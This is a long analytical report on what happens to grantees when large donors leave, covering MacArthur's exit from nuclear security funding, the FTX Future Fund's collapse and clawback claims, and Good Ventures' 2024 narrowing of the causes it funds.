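The timing of the interviews also makes the result look better. Some took place a year before the last payments, and the final ones only about seven months after them, when a careful organization could still have had some of its grant unspent. The grantee interviews covered capstone recipients, so they provide little evidence about former grantees that received no final grant and may have fared worse.

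### Toma's forecast and the claim that funding halved

Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors that helps keep a database of grants in the field. According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, her forecast began with a $2,000 grant for an analysis of no more than 2,000 words, and she wrote more than twice that.

Toma estimated that the whole field received $47 million a year, based on grants from 2014 to 2020, with about $15 million coming from MacArthur and $32 million from everyone else. She expected the capstone to add about $10 million a year until 2023, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and had just started a nuclear program, to add about another $10 million a year. The field would then have roughly as much money as before until the end of 2023. After that, without the capstone, it would have about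 $42 million a year, $5 million less than before the exit.

For this sum, Toma assumed that the other funders would stay and that nothing else would change, and she listed both assumptions as uncertain. She also called the totals misleading because MacArthur supported a number of organizations with few other major funders. If Longview gave $10 million to different groups, the field's total would recover, but those organizations would still lose their main donor.

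Others said that MacArthur's exit had cut the field's funding in half, including Longview in a description of its fund in Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. The figure probably comes from the program's launch announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, which gives two estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's funding: 54% of $51.9 million, from an index of peace and security grants for 2018, or 45% of $81 million, from ORS Impact.

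The two claims differ mainly in what they compare. The higher shares imply that MacArthur was giving $28 million or $36 million a year, far more than its average of about $18 million under the Big Bet. Databases often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the funder awards it, so a year with many large awards can exaggerate a funder's share. Toma averaged over seven years, which reduces the effect of such years and puts MacArthur's share at about a third. She then subtracted the money she expected from Longview, while those who described funding as halving counted only the loss. Her average is the better estimate of the funding lost in a normal year because of MacArthur's departure.

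Total funding for the field was also falling steeply before MacArthur announced its withdrawal, so the decline can't be attributed to the loss of one funder alone. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that draws on the same database as Toma's figures, puts the total at $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. On these numbers, funding roughly halved between 2019 and 2021. Other sources give different totals. A commenter on Todd's post cites $32.1 million for 2021, and the launch announcement's total for 2018 is much lower than Manifold's. The size of the measured decline also depends heavily on the starting year.

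The field had also been losing donors for decades. Persbo and Seyle cite a count by a former MacArthur vice president, who found 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994.

One reader of Todd's post estimated that philanthropy supplies about 1% of the money spent on preventing nuclear war, and objected that losing even all of it would therefore matter little. Todd answered that only philanthropists can pay for certain work, such as lobbying and policy proposals that should not come from any one government. His answer is convincing for the groups MacArthur funded, since a defense ministry is unlikely to pay an outside group to criticize its plans, but it does not show that the groups' work was effective.

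### Whether Longview's money came

The $10 million was the weakest part of Toma's forecast. The launch announcement had said that grants might total up to $10 million initially and that the program had no fixed budget. Toma treated this as about $10 million a year. According to Todd, the FTX Future Fund had intended to provide that much, but it collapsed in November 2022 before the money arrived. The next month, Longview added a note to its announcement saying the sum was now "to be determined as we seek new funders for this work."

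Longview already had Carl Robichaud, who had run the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants, and it had committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks. But it had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy grants in 2023. Open Philanthropy had recommended $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking (*Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*). Open Philanthropy did not make up the difference after the collapse, because it had raised its standards for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

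With $500,000 from Longview instead of $10 million, Toma's method gives total funding of $32.5 million after the capstone ended, rather than $42 million. The gap grows from $5 million to $14.5 million, nearly as much as MacArthur used to give. Todd, writing after the collapse, estimated the field's funding at $30 million a year.

Longview's program has grown since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* reports four full-time nuclear grantmakers and more than 50 grants, but not the grant amounts. The best evidence of the program's current size is a joint funding round from January 2026, in which Longview supported ten of twelve projects. Carnegie paid about $3.0 million of the $5.4 million awarded, and Longview and several other donors paid the rest, so Longview contributed at most about $2.4 million. Longview also makes other grants, and its total may have reached $10 million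 in some year, but nothing it has published shows this.

### Nuclear philanthropy since the last payments

Longview now estimates philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction at about $45 million a year worldwide, and considers less than half of it relevant to the most catastrophic risks. The total is slightly more than Toma forecast and almost as much as she found before MacArthur's exit. Yet Longview says that nobody has fully replaced MacArthur's money.

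Inflation explains part of the puzzle. US consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, the middle of Toma's period, so $45 million now buys about what $34 million bought then. Longview gives neither a year nor a method for its estimate, which may also count donors that Toma's database missed or rest on older data. The field has probably recovered some of its income since 2023, but the evidence is too weak to say how much.

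Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security work. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists 20 grants of $300,000 to $800,000 each, nearly all for specific research, training or dialogue projects. Carnegie has given about $180 million to nuclear work since 1983, while MacArthur gave about $590 million over roughly the same period.

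The main new source of money is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Carnegie Corporation of New York formed in April 2025 with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. It began with up to $10.2 million for two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, which would replace only a third of MacArthur's $15 million even if all of it were new. Some of it surely isn't, because Carnegie was already in the field.

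Nearly 500 applicants answered the consortium's first call, and the funders chose twelve projects worth $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals alone at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of the work its members thought worth considering. Some applicants may have applied only because money was available, but a shortage of good projects is clearly not what limits the field. A second call closed in May 2026.

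Unlike MacArthur's grants to its core organizations, each of the consortium's twelve awards pays for a named project, such as a study of whether inspectors could detect nuclear warheads in orbit. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) put the expected minimum at about $500,000 per grant, but nine of the twelve awards were smaller.

The money also went mostly to other organizations. Neither the Stimson Center nor the *Bulletin* appears among the recipients that Carnegie and the consortium announced in January 2026, and the Middlebury Institute appears only as a partner on another organization's project. All three may have found support elsewhere. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on the consortium's launch as the moment the field revived. If it does revive, the organizations doing the work may not be the ones MacArthur tried to preserve.

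Little evidence so far suggests that the exit caused many closures, though nobody appears to have tracked all 88 former grantees. In June 2022 Toma reported that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. MacArthur was still paying out final grants then, and she named both groups among the most creative in the field, so MacArthur's exit may have had little to do with the merger. N Square, a joint fund MacArthur had helped start, wrote that money was tight in the field and that it was reconsidering its future.

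Several capstone recipients are still operating. Ploughshares, formerly the Ploughshares Fund, was asking for year-end gifts in November 2026 in *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). The Council on Strategic Risks won one of the consortium's awards. Good Energy Collective's *2025 Impact Report* describes a new fellowship program and meetings with 31 congressional offices. Good Energy Collective works on nuclear power as a source of clean energy, so it can also raise money from climate donors, and it has received a grant from a fund for climate charities. Most organizations that work only on nuclear weapons have no such second group of donors.

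## The sudden collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Grantees of the FTX Future Fund lost their funder without notice, whereas MacArthur's grantees had almost three years to prepare. Some Future Fund grantees later had to return money they had received.

The fund launched in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Bankman-Fried, who was worth $26 billion at his peak, supplied most of the money. The Future Fund said it aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it spent most of its money on AI, pandemics and effective altruism. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year but did not disclose an endowment, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

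### What the fund promised

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Future Fund (2022), an update by its staff. Reuters found the same totals in archived copies of the fund's deleted website. About $73 million went to 25 projects that staff chose themselves. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 awards worth about $26 million. The remaining $31 million or so went out through regranting. More than 100 people could each recommend grants from a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

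About $30 million of the total was for biological risk and recovery from catastrophes. The Future Fund committed that amount in less than four months, and Open Philanthropy gave roughly as much to catastrophic biological risks in a year, according to the 2024 estimate. But three awards made up about $18 million of the Future Fund's amount, the largest of which was a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. The other 27 awards averaged less than $500,000.

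The fund promised SecureBio $1.2 million to hire several key staff for work on DNA screening, early warning of outbreaks and better protective equipment. It also backed work by the Council on Strategic Risks to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the convention and recommended a grant, which the fund approved within 24 hours. The student then chose a biosecurity policy job over a pending offer from a law firm.

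These totals count promised grants, including some that had only been offered. For example, the June update lists a biosecurity grant to MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, but MITRE decided not to finalize the grant and asked the fund to remove it from the website.

### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

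Reuters reports that the fund's team resigned on the day of the filing, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the resignation to the day before. The earlier date is probably right for American time zones, since the article appeared on the morning of the 11th. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the legitimacy of the businesses that had financed the fund and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honor many of its commitments.

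The fund left about $90 million in promised grants unpaid, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg News. In June the fund had expected to add about $25 million in grants soon, for a total of about $157 million. If it promised nothing further, it left 57% of the promised money unpaid. It probably made more grants before November, so the share may be closer to half.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a four-year doctorate at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant he had not yet received. He told Reuters of a surreal moment when "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked." His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He found none and left the next day, less than three months after the bankruptcy.

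An unpaid grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim against FTX as an unsecured creditor. In November 2022 such a claim looked nearly worthless, because FTX's customers were also trying to recover their deposits and nobody knew how much money was left.

### How a bankrupt donor's estate can demand money back

A *clawback* is a legal demand by a bankrupt donor's estate that a recipient return money already received. The estate is whatever the bankrupt company still owns or can recover, which its managers divide among creditors under court supervision. Without clawbacks, a failing company could choose who bears the losses, for example by paying a favored supplier in full the week before it went bankrupt and leaving everyone else with less.

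A *preference claim* covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. The law presumes that the company was insolvent during that period. The estate has to show that the payment settled an existing debt and that the recipient got more than it would have by waiting with the other creditors. It does not have to show wrongdoing.

A supplier can often defeat a preference claim by showing that it delivered something of equal value in exchange for the payment. A charity will struggle to show this, because a study of pandemic preparedness may be very valuable to the public but adds nothing to the estate. The charity can instead argue that the payment was a gift and did not settle a debt. This argument is weaker if the donor had signed a binding grant agreement, although such an agreement helps unpaid grantees claim their money.

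A *fraudulent transfer claim* under federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state law can extend that period. The estate can show either that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received much less than the money was worth. Despite the name, the second kind of claim does not require intent to defraud. Gifts are especially vulnerable to it because a donor gets little or nothing back.

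Some FTX grantees had received their money from the foundation's nonprofit corporation, which was not at first among the more than 130 FTX companies in the bankruptcy. Others had received it directly from bankrupt companies. A solvent intermediary did not necessarily protect a grantee, because an estate can pursue later recipients of the same money. It can't recover from a later recipient who gave value for the money in good faith and without knowing that the original transfer could be reversed. This exception protects a grantee's employees and landlord, but whether it covers the grantee is much less clear.

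Suppose Alameda sent $300,000 to the foundation in March 2022, the foundation passed it to a charity, and the charity had spent $250,000 by November. The transfer would be too old for a preference claim but recent enough for a fraudulent transfer claim. The estate would argue that Alameda was insolvent in March and got nothing in return. If the estate won, it could demand the full $300,000 from the charity, which would have only $50,000 of the grant left. Having spent the rest on charitable work would not be a defense, though the charity's staff could keep their wages.

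A case this small would probably never reach a judge. An estate can send demand letters for almost nothing, but suing over a small grant can cost more than the grant itself. The recipient has the same incentive to settle, since it could spend much of what it hoped to keep on lawyers.

### What recipients did

On February 5, 2023, FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. Many grantees waited anyway. A bankruptcy lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an essay by a grantee whose money had arrived before the 90-day window, also describes waiting to hear from the estate.

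Waiting kept a grantee's options open, but it was hard on a small organization because the unspent grant funded no work in the meantime. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, had already spent a $25,000 grant when FTX failed. Its other grant, of $350,000, had arrived in August, possibly within the 90 days, and the organization told Bloomberg News that it had no immediate plans to spend that money.

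Other recipients decided early to give the money back. By February 2023, the University of Toronto was preparing to return nearly $500,000, but two other Ontario universities would not say what they planned to do, according to *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Reevely, 2023). The news organization ProPublica (2022) announced that it would return $1.6 million, the first part of a three-year, $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation. It first had to determine who should receive the money.

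Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by a charity. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several effective altruism projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this. In return, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. These terms suggest that Effective Ventures saw little chance of keeping the 2022 money and that the estate had a much weaker case for the older gifts.

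Effective Ventures said that the repayment came from money it had received from FTX or from another donor, whom it did not name, who had agreed to this use. New donors could therefore give to its projects without paying for the settlement. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organizations, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal entity. The Charity Commission, the British regulator, investigated the British charity. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that the Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets.

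Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. It offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of what it had left. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and later filed a formal claim.

The estate also pursued much larger sums that had gone to companies. In July 2023 it sued to recover more than $71 million from the FTX Foundation, a Bankman-Fried life-science fund called Latona and several biotechnology companies, as The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science arms* (2023) reports. Nearly all of this money was investments and advance payments, and only $3.25 million was a gift.

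The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for donors, settled with FTX in October 2024. That settlement and another with Evolve Bank were worth about $21 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). Evolve's share was $12.77 million, so the foundation's was about $8 million.

The estate's two years to file new claims ended in November 2024, apparently without an extension. After that, grantees were safe under US law unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to suspend the deadline. The risk may last longer elsewhere, and one grantee in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain. When the estate asked a court to approve its settlement with the American branch of Effective Ventures, it said that suing the many smaller recipients of money through the charity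 would have been uneconomical. Most people with small grants therefore probably kept whatever they did not choose to return. Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd* reports that in July 2025 the estate also agreed to drop six lawsuits over $28.75 million in political donations.

FTX's creditors did far better than expected in 2022, which weakens the moral case for returning the money. A court filing projected that 98% of creditors other than governments would receive at least 118% of their claims in cash, according to Blockworks' *Judge approves FTX bankruptcy plan* (2024). The plan was worth about $16 billion, so the repayment from Effective Ventures added less than 0.2%. But customers could still say they had lost out, because the plan valued their holdings at November 2022 prices and cryptocurrencies had since risen sharply. A grantee deciding in February 2023 whether to return its grant also had good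 reason to think the money had come from other people's savings.

### Emergency replacement

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, invited applications from affected grantees who worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, or if they had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and applicants could attach the proposals they had sent to the Future Fund.

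Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications to replace lost grants by the standard it used for its other grants, and that it expected this standard to rise. It would give some weight to stability and continuity, but warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. It aimed to answer urgent requests first and most others within six weeks. It also invited other donors to get in touch if there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000.

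One commenter asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. A guarantee would have let grantees spend money they were holding, and it might have cost little if few claims came. Open Philanthropy declined without giving its reasons. Another commenter pointed out that insurance can attract lawsuits, since an estate is more likely to sue a small charity if it knows a rich foundation will pay. That is a good argument against announcing a guarantee, but a much weaker one against helping a particular grantee after a demand has arrived.

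Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how much it paid out through the call or how much other donors contributed. A commenter on the announcement asked about the grants five months later and got no answer. The call therefore shows at most that a large funder with suitable staff can offer help within weeks. Open Philanthropy also had to raise its standards just when many more groups needed its help. The Future Fund's collapse left Good Ventures as nearly the only large donor for some of this work, a position it later came to dislike.

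At least two of the fund's biosecurity grantees have continued similar work. SecureBio still runs the early-warning work it proposed in 2022, with support from Open Philanthropy. It is unclear how much of the Future Fund's $1.2 million SecureBio received, whether it returned any, or whether it delayed hiring. The Council on Strategic Risks was still working on biological threats in July 2026.

Both had other supporters or soon found them. The fund had existed for less than nine months when it failed, so few established organizations had built their budgets around it. MacArthur had supported some of its grantees for decades, and its exit threatened long-running work, while the Future Fund's collapse mostly stopped work that was about to begin. The people most exposed were those who had just left a job or started a degree because of a grant. Of the 262 awards in the June count, 119 were for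 less than $50,000, and nobody seems to have tracked what happened to their recipients.

### Whether grantees could have known

MITRE and Our World in Data turned down money from the fund before the collapse. The fund offered MITRE $485,000 in May 2022 for research on bioweapon security. In July it offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems. Our World in Data told Bloomberg News that it had decided against the grant while checking the donor.

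These refusals are weak evidence that the fraud was visible. Neither organization would say why it refused. They may have had good reasons that didn't involve suspecting fraud, such as objections to the grant's terms or a general distrust of cryptocurrency. There were also only two refusals, compared with roughly 200 recipients listed on the fund's website.

Some people had warned about Bankman-Fried. Commenters on the fund's resignation letter discussed concerns from people who had worked at Alameda in its early days. One commenter who raised them said he was not accusing the fund's team of knowing about fraud. A well-connected grantee might have heard such stories and concluded that Bankman-Fried was a bad person to depend on, but it would have had no evidence that customers' money was missing.

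Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, told Bloomberg News that charities could not be expected to find what professional investors had missed. Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had invested in FTX after considerable research. People closer to the money also seem to have missed the fraud. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about it. The estate's lawsuit over the life-science payments did not allege that the fund's staff had known.

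This is convincing about the fraud, but a grantee could have seen that the money was risky without discovering the fraud. Nearly all of it depended on one man's fortune, which came from a young company in a volatile industry, and the fund had not disclosed an endowment. One of its managers had said publicly that grants might come from the foundation, from a board member's donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants) or from somewhere else. 1Day Sooner's $25,000 came from North Dimension, a company that later appeared in the bankruptcy filing. A careful finance officer would have had good reason to ask why a charitable grant was coming from an unfamiliar company, even though the answer might have been innocent.

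Effective Ventures has since tightened its donor checks and hired more legal staff. A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, a post about lessons from the crisis, objected that such checks may miss a dishonest donor whom the legal system has not yet caught. Background checks mostly find existing lawsuits, sanctions and bad press, and in early 2022 most press about Bankman-Fried was good.

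Even a charity that saw the risk would usually have been right to accept the money. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a donor will fail and the bankruptcy estate will take everything back, the expected loss on a $1 million grant is $50,000 plus some legal trouble, which is small compared with what the grant can do. But the charity should plan for that possibility. It can find out which legal entity will pay and whether that entity has its own money, and it can avoid signing a long lease or hiring for three years based on one installment.

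Receiving a whole grant at once protects a charity from broken promises, and if the grant arrives early enough, it will fall outside the 90 days if the donor fails. But a larger payment also gives the estate more to demand under a fraudulent transfer claim. Small installments limit that exposure, but the charity may never receive the rest of the money. For most small groups, a single early payment is probably better, because this estate rarely found small grants worth suing over, while unpaid promises came to about $90 million.

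## Good Ventures' narrowing of what it funds

In June 2024, about a year and a half after the Future Fund collapsed, Good Ventures announced that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not close any whole program and still expected its total giving to rise, but by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It had already notified the most directly affected grantees, and it stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

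Neither organization published a list of the cuts, so outsiders compiled one from grantees' accounts. The known areas include wild animal welfare and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects. One person who followed the animal field closely also named gene editing. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a public call for affected groups to come forward, the head of Leaf wrote that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community building aimed at high-school students.

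Good Ventures also ruled out funding research on digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, described this as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures' narrowing was therefore partly a decision not to enter a new field, and some of the groups that lost out had hoped for grants but did not yet have them.

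Good Ventures kept funding biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants in the field included support for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which worked with scientists to warn against creating mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Good Ventures could have dropped a small part of biosecurity without saying so, but none of the groups that answered the public call worked in the field.

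### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures said in its statement that it had expanded too quickly. Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to focus on strategies they believed in. Dustin Moskovitz said much more in the online discussion that followed.

Moskovitz wrote that he and his colleagues had come to treat money as almost unlimited and had assumed that everything else was too. But the causes he funded also took his energy, attention and political influence, which were "more finite than capital." Insect welfare cost little, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced that insects should get money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. Small areas like this were multiplying, and he found it tiring to stand behind work he only half believed in. He chose to cut areas where he had little conviction and saw a high potential for trouble.

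Moskovitz also felt responsible for how recipients used his money. In 2019 he and Tuna made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed the couple. A public clarification barely helped. He had once proposed giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could fund unusual work on its own authority, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for those grants as well.

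This helps explain why he dropped whole categories. He said he had first tried to remove only the grants that caused problems, but couldn't predict which those would be. He could not know every grantee personally and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to defer to it.

Some of the burdens he described fell on other people. He worried that research on digital minds would encourage the public to think that AI safety was about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still saw some value in the research, and hoped that another donor would fund it and take on the work of explaining it.

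More generally, he wanted more donors. FTX's arrival had made him think others were joining him, and after it collapsed he became preoccupied with how few donors there were. He thought Good Ventures' dominance was putting others off. Good Ventures acknowledged in its statement that it was very likely giving up valuable opportunities, and hoped that a wider group of funders would make these fields more resilient.

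The missing list made that hope harder to fulfil, since donors can't easily fill a gap they don't know about. Berger invited interested funders to contact Open Philanthropy, but digital minds was the only area he named. Moskovitz defended the silence by saying that every detail he disclosed gave people more to fight about. That may well have been his experience, but the silence left small donors and affected groups to work out for themselves where money was short.

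### The critics' case

The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and its forum, LessWrong. He had a direct interest, because Good Ventures' decision had ended Open Philanthropy's support for Lightcone. He suspected that talk of limited capacity was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the areas were valuable, or wanted to avoid work that was strange or might damage their reputation.

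Moskovitz at first called the second part of this "basically right". He withdrew the remark when readers took it to mean that he cared only about publicity, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him. His other comments mostly support the broader account. His doubts about insects had nothing to do with his reputation, though the Boudin affair plainly did. Another commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures still planned to fund work on AI risk. These cuts would have been odd if good press had been the only aim. Reputation was probably one of several reasons.

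Habryka also objected to how Good Ventures had limited its funding. Lightcone could no longer get a grant, even though it works on AI safety, which Good Ventures still considered a priority. He concluded that the policy excluded particular methods, associations and conclusions within the remaining causes. Moskovitz largely accepted this description, saying that broad strokes had been necessary. He disliked the habit, common on LessWrong, of judging an idea separately from its holder's other views. He thought it made room for people with fringe opinions, and he did not want to find he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

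Some people believed the policy also kept money from right-of-center groups in the United States. In the 2024 call for affected groups, one participant denied this without giving evidence. Others pointed to older grants, including one in 2021 to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. In October 2025, however, Good Ventures became open to "a wider range" of right-of-center work on AI policy, which suggests it had been turning some such work away.

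The cuts could also affect groups that kept their funding. Habryka predicted that researchers would avoid socially awkward subjects to protect their grants, and he thought this especially dangerous in AI, where nobody knows which research will turn out to be important. Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's word, that his own decisions had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Nobody has measured the effect, and groups that drop a topic to please their funder have little reason to say so.

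At least one of the groups that lost money may have shown such caution. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024), written for supporters of the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, a new donor stepped in for several of the groups but did not publish the groups' names. The donor apparently withheld them because at least one charity feared that being linked to the rescue would damage its reputation.

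Finally, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had helped create the dependence that Moskovitz now regretted. Habryka had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that other donors could use the same system. He said that Open Philanthropy staff repeatedly discouraged both projects. When Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for support, he waited six months and then learned that it would fund only LessWrong.

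Another commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that distributed his money, and that a subsidy from Open Philanthropy would have made it less independent. Habryka answered that he had wanted help with development and running costs, and that the point of Lightspeed was to attract donors besides Tallinn. He conceded that the refusal itself was "not a crazy decision". His evidence for the wider pattern of discouragement comes mostly from private conversations. Moskovitz did not dispute the account. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had put Habryka off, and accepted much of the responsibility for the time lost.

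They also disagreed about what attracts new donors. Habryka argued that odd, intellectually adventurous projects had drawn in people such as Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur behind the Navigation Fund. Moskovitz thought these projects had made the movement less appealing to most other funders. Soon afterward the Navigation Fund took over much of the abandoned work on animals. This fits Habryka's argument, but it is also what Moskovitz had hoped would happen if he left.

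### How a small cut can remove most of a sub-area's money

Other donors provided 15% of Open Philanthropy's money in 2024, a little over $100 million. That puts the total near $670 million and Good Ventures' part near $570 million. Cutting Good Ventures' part by just under 5% would remove at most about $28 million a year. The animal welfare program kept its whole budget and moved the money to other work on animals.

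Wild Animal Initiative received $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about a third of one percent of Good Ventures' giving but half of the charity's budget. Open Philanthropy provided 80% to 90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's money. The Arthropoda Foundation, which supports scientists who study insect welfare, was still trying to replace the funding those scientists had lost. Its founders wrote in *Help fund insect welfare science* (2024) that ordinary science funders would not pay for such research.

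The three groups whose end dates are public had about 14 months to two years before their existing grants ran out. Good Ventures gave less time than MacArthur but far more than the Future Fund. One commenter compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American law requires extra notice because so many people must look for similar jobs at once.

The Navigation Fund, which had begun operating the year before, then made a non-binding promise to support the animal groups that had been receiving regular grants from Open Philanthropy, at their old level until the end of 2026. Wild Animal Initiative's Open Philanthropy grant ran until June 2026, so the new money was for the last six months of that year. It came to about $1 million, enough for three months at the charity's existing rate of spending.

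The Navigation Fund promised to preserve existing grants, but Wild Animal Initiative still expected to cut its budget by about 40% because it did not want to depend on another single donor. It planned to keep most of its staff and reduce its grants to university researchers by 50% to 80%, so much of the loss would fall on scientists who had never applied to Open Philanthropy. The charity had also expected Open Philanthropy to keep increasing its support, for example by helping to start a field trial of wildlife contraception. The Navigation Fund's promise did not cover such projects. The fund was due to decide in late 2026 whether to continue into 2027.

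Rethink Priorities had more sources of income but still replaced only part of the lost funding. The research group compares ways of doing good, and works on human health and AI as well as animals. It told the 2024 call that much of its work in the previous 18 months had relied on money for farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain the group's insect research through 2026, but the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also believed, with less certainty, that it had lost significant support for research on digital minds. It had raised some replacement money, but no donor had made a long-term commitment.

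A year later, Rethink Priorities was still working on invertebrates, but only with money that donors had restricted to that purpose. In a discussion of Davis (2025), *Rethink Priorities 2025 results, 2026 plans and funding needs*, a staff member said the group expected to spend about $915,000 on this work through the end of 2026. Its core budget for that year was $7.5 million. The group would not add unrestricted money, because it had little, needed reserves, and knew that several of its main unrestricted donors had other preferences. One reader welcomed this, because if the group had been using general funds, a new gift for invertebrates might have freed that money for something else. But it also means the work has no other funding if the restricted gifts stop.

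Open Philanthropy had meanwhile agreed to match up to $400,000 in donations to Rethink Priorities' global health team. When a funder narrows its giving rather than stopping altogether, a group can lose funding for one program and still need the same funder for another. Such a group has reason to be tactful in public, so open complaints probably understate how unhappy grantees were.

Under the limits that Good Ventures set in 2024, cuts could also do serious harm in biosecurity while Good Ventures truthfully said that it was not exiting the field. Biosecurity grants were $30 million that year, so a cut of just under 10% could have removed almost $3 million, nearly as much as SecureBio's whole grant for outbreak detection. The same percentage of the 2026 grants, which were over $150 million, would be about $15 million, slightly more than the three other specialist funders in the 2024 estimate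 gave in a year.

### The partial reversal

Open Philanthropy updated the announcement on October 1, 2025, about sixteen months after publishing it. Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, more right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, since it could already take promising projects to other donors. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

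Other funders had already entered the digital minds field. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures invited applications for research and fellowships, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025). Longview ran another call that closed in July 2026. Here the exit led more donors to enter the field, or at least did not stop them, though fast-rising public interest in AI may have drawn them in anyway. Digital minds was also the only abandoned area that Berger had publicly offered to other funders.

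A later reversal is of little use to a group that has already closed or moved to another subject. But it shows that donors who leave because of their own doubts can return if they change their minds. A group with enough money to keep operating may do well to stay in touch with them.

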